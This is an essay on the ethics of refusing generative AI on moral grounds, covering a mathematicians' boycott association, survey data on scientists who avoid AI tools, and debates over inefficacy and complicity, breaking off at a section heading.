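# Refusing a Technology on Moral Grounds: Boycotts, Integrity and the Consequentialist Objections

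## What it is to refuse a technology on principle

Principled refusal of a technology means declining to use it, or to help make it, because one thinks doing so would be wrong. It does not include avoiding a tool because it is useless or awkward. Physicists have turned down weapons work, Amish congregations decide together which machines to allow, and the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry would not buy a computer. Such people interest moral philosophers because they often give up a good deal by refusing, while others usually go on developing and using the technology anyway. The leading case today is generative AI, software that produces text, images, computer code and, lately, mathematical proofs on request.

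### The Association for Human Mathematics

Mathematicians offer an unusually clear example because they put their refusal in writing. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (2026) that twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had protested against a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. They issued the protest on 11 September 2026, a week after an AI system settled one of the biggest open problems in the subject. The next day, a group of mathematicians at all career stages announced the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), or AHM, on the blog *Proofs and Prompts*. The association's main stated goal was to protect mathematics and its practitioners from "the jaws of AI companies".

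Anyone in the research community from graduate students upward can join the Association for Human Mathematics for free by publicly accepting the two commitments on its *Members* page. Members promise not to supply commercial AI companies with technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity. They also promise not to publish mathematical texts that AI models have generated, including papers, books, referee reports and lecture notes. They agree to tell their collaborators about both promises. Members can also make an optional commitment to join an "AI-free caucus", whose members find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting an AI model.

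In early October the association listed 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). The caucus's share stayed at about two thirds. So roughly one member in three has promised not to help the companies or publish machine-written text, but remains free to use AI in research.

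The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) had its first open conflict that same month. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts that it presented as solving a number of high-profile mathematical problems. The AHM replied a day later with objections that did not depend on the proofs being wrong. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, from which, on the AHM's account, the company claimed its legitimacy. That group had opened its advice by telling frontier AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models. The statement called the release of so many files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop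 working with OpenAI.

### What exactly a refuser refuses

A person can refuse to help build a technology, by withholding labour, knowledge or a good name from its makers, or refuse to use the finished product. The AHM's promise about AI companies concerns building, so a member may still ask a chatbot for a counterexample. The promise about publication restricts use only in the writing, so a member may find a proof with a model's help as long as she writes it up herself. Only the caucus's members promise not to use AI in research, and even they remain free to use it for other tasks, such as drafting an email. News coverage can easily blur these differences. The French site Developpez.com said in a headline that more than a thousand mathematicians had pledged not to use AI in their research (*Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA dans leurs recherches*), when about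 650 had.

A person can consistently object to building a technology but not to using it. A mathematician might think a chatbot harmless in her own hands and still not want her expertise to go into a company's next model. Someone can also consistently hold the opposite position, as an engineer might if she worked on the safety of AI systems for a living but never let one write her letters.

Refusers also differ in whether they act alone. In *Why I Don't Use AI*, the programmer Andy Balaam (2025) writes in the first person singular about his choice to avoid large language models, the systems behind chatbots. His abstention doesn't depend on anyone else joining him. A boycott is an organised refusal by many people to deal with a company, product or institution because of a perceived wrong. The AHM's promise not to work with AI companies fits this definition well, because members sign it publicly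 and on common terms, and the association has singled out one company by name since October. The caucus is less clearly a boycott. It is organised and concerns a product, but the AHM justifies it more by the inherent value of human mathematics and solidarity with colleagues who abstain than by anything a company has done.

Boycotts and private abstention can differ in purpose. People who organise a boycott normally want the target to change its conduct, so the boycott can fail to achieve its aim. A private abstainer may have no such aim. In practice the two overlap. Balaam moves from abstaining to campaigning at the end of his essay, where he asks readers who agree with him to help make their employers more sceptical of AI.

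Balaam also distinguishes moral reasons, which concern what the refuser owes to others or may decently do, from prudential reasons, which concern her own interests. His moral reasons are the environmental damage of AI, the badly paid and sometimes traumatising work of the people who label training data, the biased and dangerous output, and the use of creative work without regard for its licences. His "other reasons" are a finding that AI tools made open-source programmers 19% less productive, evidence that doctors who used AI grew worse at spotting cancer, and the prospect that employers will use AI as an excuse for job cuts. The sorting is imperfect, since job cuts and missed cancers also hurt people other than the refuser.

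A rough way to separate moral reasons for refusing a tool from prudential ones is to imagine that the tool works flawlessly and costs nothing. Only the moral reasons would remain. Progress in AI has created something like this situation in practice. Balaam's productivity figure comes from tools of early 2025, but by November 2026 Chu, in *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* (2026), was describing AI agents that solved in hours questions that had occupied mathematicians for decades. Anyone who stayed away only because the tools were poor has lost much of that reason, but Balaam's complaint about licences is unaffected.

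Refusing a technology for oneself also differs from calling for a ban, which would restrain everybody, including people who see nothing wrong with the technology. Actu Alt Plus points out that AHM membership is a public signature and not a rule of any journal or university. But the association's October statement also addressed mathematicians who had never joined, and it has announced working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policy. Any policy a journal adopted from those groups would bind authors who had signed nothing.

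A person can also want rules for a technology without refusing to use it. Earlier in 2026 the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which, The Next Web reported, does not oppose AI in mathematics. The declaration criticises AI companies for training models on published papers without consent and for announcing results by press release before other mathematicians have examined them. Someone who wants to bind others by a rule has to justify it to people who reject her moral view, whereas someone who only refuses the technology herself has to answer mainly for her own choice. Chu's article calls abstaining mathematicians "AI vegans", and the nickname fits in this respect, because many vegans don't want to stop others from selling meat.

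### Two ways to judge a refusal

Whether a refusal is right depends partly on what makes any act right, and moral philosophers disagree about that. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Other philosophers believe in deontological constraints, which are moral limits on what one may do that hold even when crossing them would bring better results.

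Suppose an AI company offers a mathematician a well-paid contract to write hard problems for testing its next model. She believes the company trained its earlier models on her colleagues' papers without permission, and that this was wrong. If she declines, an equally able colleague will sign within the week and the model will come out the same. If she accepts, she can spend the fee on a doctoral student's salary. A consequentialist, who compares the outcomes of each choice, would advise her to accept. The advice would reverse if, for example, nobody else could write the problems or her refusal would embarrass the company into asking permission.

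Suppose instead that there is a constraint against taking part in the use of people's work without their consent, and that writing the problems would breach it. Then she should decline, regardless of the doctoral student's salary. She should decline even if taking the contract would keep it from two colleagues who would serve the company more eagerly, because the constraint limits her own actions and does not require her to minimize the total number of breaches.

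Neither view settles the matter without further argument. Consequentialists don't object to refusal itself but judge it by what it achieves. Someone who believes in constraints has to show that writing test problems amounts to taking part in the wrong. That is a question about complicity, or sharing responsibility for a wrong that others carry out.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) draws on both ways of thinking. Much of its home page is about results, arguing that students are losing the chance to gain deep understanding, that journals face an explosion of submissions with AI co-authors, and that companies use mathematics to advertise their products whatever the effect on the discipline. The AHM concludes that mathematicians "thus have an obligation to take action", basing the duty on these consequences. But it also says that, in light of the industry's social, environmental and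 economic effects, "we strive not to be complicit". This reason concerns the members' own participation, and it could still hold if their abstention changed nothing. The claim that mathematical writing should have human authorship can be read either way, as a means of preserving understanding or as a standard that holds regardless of results.

The AHM asks its members to promise certain conduct but does not ask them to accept a moral theory, so a consequentialist and a believer in moral constraints can make the same promise. If the campaign plainly failed, only the consequentialist would lose her main reason to stay.

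Some mathematicians reject the AHM's picture of what is under threat. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls the idea of mathematics as a community of shared understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". In his view, mathematicians have always valued being first to prove a new theorem far more than explaining a known proof well, and AI companies have merely taken that culture to its extreme. If he is right, the AHM is defending an ideal that mathematicians have not lived up to. That ideal is respectable to defend, but the AHM would find it harder to put all the blame on outsiders.

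### Why scientists stay away from AI

People who join an association against AI companies are not typical of everyone who avoids AI. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader view. Between 10 July and 25 August 2025, the researchers surveyed 868 scientists who write code for their research. They asked those who had never tried AI coding tools, or had given them up, to explain why in their own words. They received 210 written answers and sorted them by theme, and an answer could count under several themes. The table lists every theme that occurred at least nine times.

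| Reason for not using AI coding tools | Answers (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Wants to build up or keep own programming skill | 45 |
| Ethical concerns | 45 |
| Has no need of such tools | 42 |
| Tools save no time | 41 |
| Output is inaccurate | 40 |
| Existing tools are enough | 21 |
| Does not know the tools well | 19 |
| Privacy | 10 |
| Enjoys programming | 9 |
| Learning the tool takes too long | 9 |

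Ethics ties for first place, although the question did not mention it. Still, nearly four in five answers contain no ethical concern, and the 45 people who raised one are about 5% of the whole sample. Even that figure may be slightly too high. Within the ethical answers, O'Brien and colleagues counted 25 mentions of the environment and 24 of the companies and their practices, but also 13 of general mistrust in AI systems. Their example of mistrust is a remark about the technology's "serious limitations", which sounds more like a complaint about quality than a moral objection. On the other hand, the researchers asked only people who did not use the tools, so the count excludes scientists who had the same scruples but used them anyway. The question was also about using AI, not about helping to build it.

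The wording of the answers shows that not everyone who refuses AI on moral grounds would refuse it in all circumstances. One scientist wrote that the environmental and social impact "isn't worth the small amount of time they would save me". This weighs harms against benefits, and a bigger saving of time might change the answer. Another would use AI only "if I am desperate", so a strong enough need would override the objection. A respondent who called the training of AI "basically theft" comes closer to a constraint.

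O'Brien and colleagues stress that they used a convenience sample. Of the 868 respondents, 843 were in the United States, and nearly all worked at universities, so the percentages should not be generalized to all scientists. Complaints about slow or faulty tools also concern the AI of mid-2025. A repeat of the survey now would probably find fewer such complaints, with ethics making up a larger share of the reasons given by those who still abstain.

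### The price and the question

As tools improve, people also give up more by refusing them. At the MIT panel that Chu describes, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years. A mathematician who refuses the new AI systems competes with colleagues who use them, and will often come second if Zibrowius is right about what the profession rewards. The Leiden Declaration, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Mathematicians raise the alarm of AI threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026), warns that hiring and funding may come to favour AI for its own sake, and so leave out researchers who will not use technology from organisations whose values they do not share. Some employees can ask their employer for an accommodation, a change to the job that spares them from acting against a sincere belief, but a mathematician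 competing to prove a theorem has nobody to ask for one.

It is uncertain what this sacrifice achieves. Companies that can set thousands of agents to work on a single problem may not notice the loss of one consultant or subscriber. Scientists who refused to work on weapons faced the same objection, that somebody else would do the work.

The difficulty arises whether or not the AHM judges AI companies correctly. Suppose a person has good grounds for thinking it wrong to use some technology or help build it. She will lose a great deal by refusing, perhaps her career, and as far as anyone can tell the technology will go on much as before whatever she does. Is it still right for her to refuse, or is she giving up good she could have done? If it is right, is it only permissible, or would she act wrongly by going along?

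## The consequentialist objection: whether one refusal changes anything

A consequentialist can agree with a refuser that a technology does great harm and still see no point in refusing it. According to the inefficacy objection, one person's abstention makes no difference to the harm and so has no moral point. The strongest version also counts the good that a refuser gives up. Someone deciding whether to use a harmful tool might reason like this:

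1. The harm will be the same whether or not I abstain.
2. Abstaining costs me something, and it costs the people I could have helped with the tool.
3. Only the results of an act bear on whether it is right.
4. So I have no duty to abstain, and if other people would lose enough by my abstaining, I have a duty to use the tool.

Premise 3 is consequentialism, which people who believe in moral constraints reject. But most of them think results matter to some extent, so they also have reason to care whether premise 1 is true.

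In *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*, the philosopher Mark Budolfson (2020) imagines a case in which both of the first two premises seem to hold. A coffee shop's managers make their staff work on Thanksgiving for no extra pay. The shop will open whether or not one particular customer comes, and the little she spends won't affect the managers' plans for next year. If she goes and leaves a big tip, the staff end up better off than if she had stayed away in protest. She could do the same good by handing over the tip without buying a coffee, but the good lost by refusing a tool can be harder to replace. If a translator at a refugee charity could answer twice as many letters by using AI, her refusal leaves half of those letters unanswered.

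The software engineer R. W. Blickhan (2026) reasons in much this way about AI in *I Will No Doubt Get Lots Of Productive Work Done*, which sets out a personal policy on language models. Blickhan pays $20 a month, on and off, to Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and weighs the tool's usefulness against the industry's harms. One small program took about a minute of prompting instead of two or three hours of work. Blickhan argues that because Anthropic has raised billions of dollars, one person's decision "contributes a proportionally tiny amount to the ongoing harms".

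Blickhan has a point about usefulness, but the word "proportionally" is a mistake. A consequentialist asks how much harm an act adds, not what fraction of the world's harm it makes up. A pickpocket who takes $100 does the same damage even if other thieves took billions that year. A tiny fraction of a very large harm can still outweigh one person's convenience.

In *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI*, the programmer Greg Wilson (2026) accepts only part of the objection. He answers the claim that one person's abstention makes no difference with "Yes, and one raindrop won't wear away a mountain." He thinks that nobody has to do everything, but that this is no excuse for doing nothing. Yet he says that refusing AI and telling others to refuse it feels like choosing to be "righteous but ineffective", because he doesn't believe people will stop using it. He doubts that enough others will join in, which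 is compatible with thinking that each abstention would count if they did.

An advice columnist at *The New York Times*, quoted by the design studio Big Medium, said something similar to a reader who found AI immoral. The columnist told him that his own choice would make little difference to the technology companies, and that he should use AI sparingly and put his outrage into organised political action. But as the philosopher Julia Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, one more signature on a petition, or one more person at a protest, is about as unlikely to change a government's decision as one more abstainer is to change a company's. If having little effect were a good reason not to abstain, it would usually be a good reason not to protest either.

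### The butcher who orders by the crate

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, thinks that premise 1 is usually false, and that people believe it because they confuse a small chance of making a difference with no chance at all. The main example in his *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) is a butcher who sells factory-farmed chickens and orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. This is a threshold effect, in which most single choices change nothing, but one that pushes the total past some level changes a great deal.

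A customer who doesn't know how many birds the butcher has sold should consider her expected effect. To find it, she multiplies the size of each possible effect by its probability and adds the results. She has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens, and a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing:

(1/25 × 25) + (24/25 × 0) = 1 chicken.

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect. If the butcher ordered 1,000 birds at a time, her chance of affecting an order would fall to 1 in 1,000, but the order would be for 1,000 birds, so the expected effect would still be one chicken. She therefore doesn't need to know how the butcher orders, as long as he restocks roughly as many birds as he sells.

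Kagan then corrects a detail by pointing out that a single purchase affects the butcher's order only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, so being the 25th or 50th customer is not enough. Suppose that 67 people buy a chicken, so the butcher orders two crates. If the 50th customer had walked past, the next one would have become the 50th, the total would have been 66 and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. None of the 67 made any difference. But if exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have saved a whole crate by staying away. A customer who has no idea of the total should treat each of the 25 possible remainders as equally likely, which again gives her a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 birds.

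Kagan wants to use this calculation to condemn a single purchase for its own expected results. He rejects assigning each buyer an equal share of the total harm, because a person's share of a result need not match what she changed. If five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough, the fifth can't justify her choice by claiming five of those lives when she could have saved someone else. He also doesn't rely on rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

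To condemn buying the chicken, Kagan also has to assume that a chicken suffers more than the buyer enjoys her dinner. This assumption matters when we apply the argument to other cases. Suppose that *n* people do the same thing, that together they cause harm *B* and benefit *g*, and that each is equally likely to trigger the harm. Then the expected value of each act is (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative if the practice as a whole does more harm than good and positive if the reverse is true. The formula therefore implies that Kagan's customer should not buy the chicken, but also that someone who thinks AI is beneficial on balance should subscribe.

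Kagan also admits an exception. Suppose a reliable informant tells the customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. She then knows that her purchase would bring the total to 67 and change nothing. Kagan accepts that, leaving aside any influence on other shoppers, a consequentialist has no objection to her buying one. Much of the later dispute is about whether such knowledge is as rare as he thinks.

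### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson objects that people often know that they are nowhere near a threshold. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) describes Richard, who prints cheap paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the sale that crossed this threshold would cause 5,000 more shirts to be printed. On Kagan's reasoning, each customer should have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of making that sale happen. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record knows that he will almost certainly not sell exactly 18,001 shirts this month. Her chance is therefore far below 1 in 5,000, and the expected number of extra shirts printed because of her purchase is close to zero.

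We can imagine the butcher's shop with the same slack. The butcher still buys in crates of 25, but he always orders at least four a day and sells whatever is left to a pet-food maker. Apart from our customer, people buy an average of 60 chickens a day. He orders a fifth crate for the next day only if he sells more than 90, so one purchase matters only if the others buy exactly 90. How likely that is depends on how much his sales vary, which the standard deviation measures. If sales follow a bell curve, about two days in three fall within one standard deviation of the average.

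| Butcher's ordering | Chance that one purchase triggers a crate | Expected extra chickens |
|---|---|---|
| No slack, as in Kagan's example | 1 in 25 | 1 |
| Slack, standard deviation of 20 | 1 in 154 | 0.16 |
| Slack, standard deviation of 15 | 1 in 278 | 0.09 |
| Slack, standard deviation of 10 | 1 in 2,256 | 0.01 |
| Slack, standard deviation of 5 | about 1 in 800 million | practically 0 |

The butcher wastes an average of 40 birds a day in all four rows with slack, yet the customer's expected effect ranges from a sixth of a chicken to nothing. Budolfson himself writes that the reliability of the buffers matters more than their size. A shop with very steady sales insulates its suppliers from any one customer almost completely, unlike a shop that throws away just as much but has erratic sales.

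Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's business more than Kagan's butcher. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date, which absorbs small changes in sales before they reach a farm. Ranchers with their own land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and many respond to a bad year by feeding the herd less. Those who lease public land tend to use every grazing permit available. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) quotes a related objection that Nefsky made to Kagan in 2011. She thought if one butcher ordered fewer birds, the distributor might look for another client while the farm went on producing as much as it could.

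Budolfson thinks this creates a problem for consequentialism. If factory farmers deliberately bred more animals and wasted more meat, so that no single purchase could ever affect production, they would cause more suffering than before, but a consequentialist would have less reason to object to buying from them. A consequentialist could answer that such farmers would deserve more blame and their customers less, though few people who boycott a company would be content with that.

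### What a buyer can know

Slack does not by itself show that one purchase is harmless. In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman accept that buffers exist, but argue that a shopper can learn almost nothing from them about how close she is to a threshold. They distinguish buffers that sales run down from waste that stays constant. If an egg producer refills a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, the warehouse works like a large crate, and Kagan's calculation applies to it. If a supermarket throws away about the same amount of chicken however much it sells, that waste doesn't absorb a change in sales, so the shop still has to adjust its orders.

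McMullen and Halteman also answer the point that farmers always produce as much as they can. Most farms carry on when the price drops, but those barely making a profit may lose a contract, receive their next flock late or leave the business. McMullen and Halteman estimate that this takes six months to a year. Because margins in farming and food retailing are thin, competition also pushes firms to keep waste low.

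Budolfson compares a shopper to a voter in a large election where one candidate has a reliable lead. McMullen and Halteman reply that a voter can read the polls, whereas a shopper rarely knows what is happening in her own supermarket, let alone further up the supply chain. Their reply seems right for all shoppers except insiders.

An employee who has seen her shop's sales record and ordering rule may know that one more sale will change nothing, but an ordinary customer must allow that her butcher may keep little slack. If she thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that her butcher is like Kagan's, and that otherwise she can't affect his orders, her expected effect is a tenth of a chicken.

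Isaacs and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by reasoning from large changes to small ones. They grant Budolfson that nothing guarantees a chance of exactly 1 in *n*. But suppose that Americans bought an extra million chickens in one week, scattered across the country, and that farms raised about 760,000 more as a result. That total is the sum of the effects of each successive purchase, so these effects can't all be smaller than 0.76. One purchase could have a negligible effect only if it were much less effective than others in the series, and a shopper ordinarily has no reason to think hers is so unusual.

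Richard's customers do have such a reason, because they know that the next few shirts he sells will change nothing and that the 18,001st would change a lot. The argument of Isaacs and colleagues therefore depends on how much buyers know, just as Kagan's does. But Isaacs and colleagues also show that purchases can have a noticeable effect even when a business's orders seem quite stable. Their example, taken from the philosopher Andrew Chignell, is an imaginary restaurant chain that orders a million chickens every month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches. Although its sales have stayed in that range for ten years, they calculate that each chicken's worth of sandwiches leads to more than 0.08 of an extra chicken.

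Slack is also a problem for the view that everyone together ought to abstain but no individual needs to. In *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?*, Chappell (2020) argues that the best reasons for thinking one abstention useless apply to the group as well. If a supply chain's buffers would absorb the loss of one customer and also the loss of every customer likely to join her, the group achieves nothing either. For example, if an AI company would build exactly the same data centres after losing all 1,008 members of the Association for Human Mathematics, a consequentialist has no more reason to want all of them to cancel than to want one of them to. If losing all of them would matter, then at least one of the cancellations matters, and a member who can't tell which one has some chance that it is hers.

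### How far output falls

The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimate that if someone gives up a pound of chicken, total consumption falls by 0.76 pounds, and Isaacs and colleagues use this figure. For the other foods Norwood and Lusk studied, the fall is 0.91 of an egg for each egg given up and, for each pound given up, 0.74 pounds for pork, 0.69 for veal, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk.

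Total consumption falls by less than the abstainer gives up because lower demand brings down the price, and other people then buy a little more. Their extra purchases offset between about a tenth and nearly half of the abstainer's reduction. That is a real loss, but far smaller than the near-total loss Budolfson describes.

These estimates may be too low for the long run. *How Much Does Consumption Affect Production?*, a post on an online forum, argues that production should eventually follow consumption roughly one for one, since producers who can't adjust their herds this month can do so over several years. However, Norwood and Lusk estimated how a whole market responds to a change in demand and then expressed the result per pound; they did not observe the effect of one shopper's decision. Applying their result to one person requires assuming that her purchase is roughly typical, which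 Budolfson denies.

Economic theory gives that assumption some support. Trammell's *Ethical Consumerism* uses a model of a whole economy to show that, as the economy grows, one consumer's effect on the price shrinks towards nothing, but her effect on the quantity produced does not. A buyer in a huge market can therefore change how much is produced even if she can't move the price. For food, then, the evidence favours Kagan's conclusion over premise 1, though it doesn't support his claim that the expected effect is always about one unit.

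### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks both sides wrongly assume that an act can help to bring about a result only if it makes a difference to that result. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), she gives the example of voting in a large election. Many voters feel that they are helping to get their candidate elected, even though they don't expect their own ballot to decide the result. Nefsky thinks they are right that they are helping.

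She needs this idea because she believes some acts have no chance of making a difference. In one of her cases, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives every man one ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which is too little to change how thirsty he feels. Yet if everyone keeps their pint, the men go on suffering.

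Kagan denies that such cases are possible. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds so little current that the victim supposedly can't feel it. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when all thousand are on. If no switch changed how he felt, he would give the same answer after each one and would still say "no pain" at the end. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and each person at a switch has some chance of flipping that one. If Kagan is right, the water cart is another threshold case, and dealing with it does not require Nefsky's idea.

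A person can take part in a collective effort without helping. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) describes two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them, but the quarter can't buy anything whatever the others do. Putting it in would add to the money in the machine without helping the hikers. On her view, a contribution helps only if it can still play a part in determining the outcome. If someone has arranged for a machine to fill the water cart to the top regardless, pouring in a pint no longer helps anyone.

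Nefsky also objects to expected-value reasoning in cases where an act does have a small chance of making a difference. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and often flies away for the weekend, with Ms Green, who lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If the distances are such that one Sunday drive and one trip to the woods cause the same emissions and give the same pleasure, the two trips have the same expected value. Either both are wrong, which seems too hard on Ms Green, or both are fine, which lets Ms Lavish carry on as before.

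Her solution is an imperfect duty, which requires people to do something enough of the time but not on every occasion. Ms Green meets it and Ms Lavish doesn't. Wilson's remark that nobody has to do everything fits this view well, as does the attitude of the scientist in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues who would use AI only if desperate. A consequentialist could reply that the two trips are equally bad, and that Ms Lavish is worse only because she makes so many such trips. That seems a tolerable answer, since it still condemns her way of life far more than Ms Green's.

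Other philosophers doubt Nefsky's account. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo questions whether the fact that an act would help gives anyone a reason to do it if the result will be the same without it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that the account fails to meet Nefsky's own standards for a solution. Even if the account is right, a strict consequentialist can't use it, because she compares only the world in which she abstains with the world in which she doesn't. If they are equally good, she has no reason to choose one over the other. Nefsky's reason for refusing is still about results, but refusers have to give up premise 3 to use it.

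### A paid AI subscription

An AI subscriber usually pays the producer directly, whereas a butcher or wholesaler stands between the person who buys a chicken and the farmer. But an AI company doesn't have to produce another unit for each customer, and it may build data centres long before it has enough customers to use them. The effect of one person's refusal therefore depends on how the company decides how much computing capacity to build.

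In this invented example, a company has 10 million subscribers, each paying $240 a year. It rents capacity in blocks that cost $10 million a year each. One subscriber is thinking of cancelling because she objects to the harm that data centres do.

Suppose first that the company sets capacity by revenue and spends half of every subscription dollar on computing. Her cancellation removes $120 from that budget. Like Kagan's butcher, who orders by the crate, the company can rent only whole blocks, so she has a $120 in $10 million chance, about 1 in 83,000, of causing it to rent one fewer. Multiplying that chance by the block's $10 million price gives an expected cut of $120 a year.

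Suppose the company bases the capacity it rents on usage figures. One block serves 100,000 people at $100 a year each, and the company rents a quarter more as a reserve for busy periods. Her departure then cuts expected spending by $125 a year. The reserve makes her effect larger because the company keeps it in proportion to use. If instead the company had slack of Budolfson's kind, such as enough rented capacity for twice its present users, and would revise its plans only if 4 million of them left, her expected effect would be close to zero.

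She would also have to act differently under the first two rules. If the company's spending depends on its revenue, she can reduce that spending by moving to a free account, even if she uses the tool as much as ever. If it depends on usage, moving to a free account achieves nothing, but using the tool less reduces the spending.

Estimates of her effect vary most when it depends on investors' expectations. Suppose investors look at the yearly growth in subscribers, which the company reports to the nearest percentage point, and withhold $500 million a year in computing funds for each point lost. With 10 million subscribers, a point is 100,000 people. She has a 1 in 100,000 chance of lowering the reported figure, so her expected effect is $5,000 a year, many times what she pays. But if investors have already committed their money for the period, or care only about how capable the next model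 is, her expected effect is zero.

| How the company sets capacity | Expected fall in yearly spending if one subscriber cancels (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Half of revenue goes on computing | $120 |
| Measured usage, plus a reserve of a quarter | $125 |
| Large surplus already in place | about $0 |
| Investors who react to each point of growth | $5,000 |
| Investors who have already committed the money | $0 |

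The true effect could be a mixture of these. It could also be smaller than any mixture would suggest if her leaving lets the company offer everyone else more generous limits, just as a fall in the price of chicken attracts other buyers. If the company is already renting every block it can get, her cancellation may only free up room for another user. Ranchers who already use every available grazing permit are in a similar position.

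McMullen and Halteman's case for responsive markets also applies only in part. It relies on farms and shops whose margins are too thin to absorb waste for long. A company that can spend its investors' money ahead of its revenue is under less pressure to cut waste, so Budolfson's doubts have more force here than they do for chicken. But his argument also requires the subscriber to know that she is far from any threshold, and she can't learn that from the company's size. Blickhan's observation that Anthropic has raised billions is compatible with every row of the table.

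Even with a definite figure, she would still have to compare the harm with the good she gives up by cancelling. Suppose, again inventing the number, that each dollar spent on computing does 25 cents' worth of harm to other people. If her subscription leads to $120 of spending a year, it does $30 of expected harm. If it saves her even one afternoon of work, or lets the charity's translator answer a few dozen more letters, a consequentialist will probably tell her to keep it. At $5,000 of spending, the expected harm is $1,250, and the advice would change for many users. It would also change if each dollar did much more harm, as some refusers believe.

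Kagan's arithmetic shows that one subscriber among millions can matter, but whether she should cancel depends on how the company plans its capacity, how much harm and good that capacity does, and how much she and the people she helps would lose. The inefficacy objection succeeds in some cases and fails in others, so anyone who relies on it or dismisses it needs evidence about their own case.

This calculation doesn't cover some of the wrongs that refusers complain about. Cancelling a subscription may slightly reduce the number of data centres a company builds next year, but it can't undo the copying of books and programs that the company has already used to train its models. If a subscriber still thinks that copying makes it wrong to pay, her reason can't be that paying would cause it.

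## Refusing so as not to take part in a wrong

Someone who believes that an AI company stole the books it trained on may refuse to pay the company because she doesn't want to be complicit in the theft. Many people think complicity is wrong in itself. If they are right, the inefficacy objection doesn't affect her reason for refusing. But she still has to explain how she can share in a wrong that would have happened without her, and whether using software counts as sharing in it.

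### Joining in without making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz gave the best-known defence of this idea in his book *Complicity* (2000). He argues that a person is accountable for what a group does when she intentionally plays a part in it, whatever difference her part makes. Most people assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened, but Kutz thinks these assumptions excuse too many people.

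Peter Levine's blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes a discussion of this view that centred on the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 planes took part, and 999 would have killed just as many civilians, so each of the 8,000 airmen could truthfully say that he had made no difference. Levine doesn't think anyone should accuse them individually of homicide, but he thinks they have a moral connection to the deaths that someone at home in Iowa lacks. He thinks they owe regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps some support for peace with post-war Germany. If an airman didn't care what had happened because his own bombs hadn't changed the death toll, Levine would think him morally defective.

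Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, finds the same idea in criminal law. Judge Tally of Alabama knew that his brothers-in-law meant to kill Ross, and he wired a telegraph operator not to deliver a message warning him. The court held that Tally was guilty if he had taken away a single chance of escape, even one Ross might not have used. Kutz adds a variation in which Tally hands the killers a spare rifle in case theirs jam. Their guns work, so the spare has no effect on the murder, but Tally is still an accomplice. Kutz concludes that an accomplice's act must be of a kind that could have helped, even if it did not help on that occasion.

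Kutz's real target is the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending brutal interrogation after the attacks of September 2001. He thinks they were complicit even though the interrogators might well have gone ahead without them, and he is prepared to include abuses that came before the memoranda. He argues that approving a past wrong can make someone complicit if the approval makes others more likely to repeat it.

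It is harder to say who counts as taking part in a group's action. Levine mentions the Washington Beltway, a ring road where nearly everyone drives too fast and, by his account, at least one person dies every day. No single driver adds to the danger, and one who slowed down might increase it, so it is unclear whether she is taking part in the deaths. Someone who pays for an AI model seems closer to this driver than to a bomber's crew, because she only wants help with her letters, whereas the crew carried out a common plan. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, finds it difficult to see a purchase as joining in a group's action at all. Kutz's account applies more naturally to people who help to build a technology. For example, an engineer who writes the program that collects the books knows the plan and acts to carry it out.

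### Contribution and its degrees

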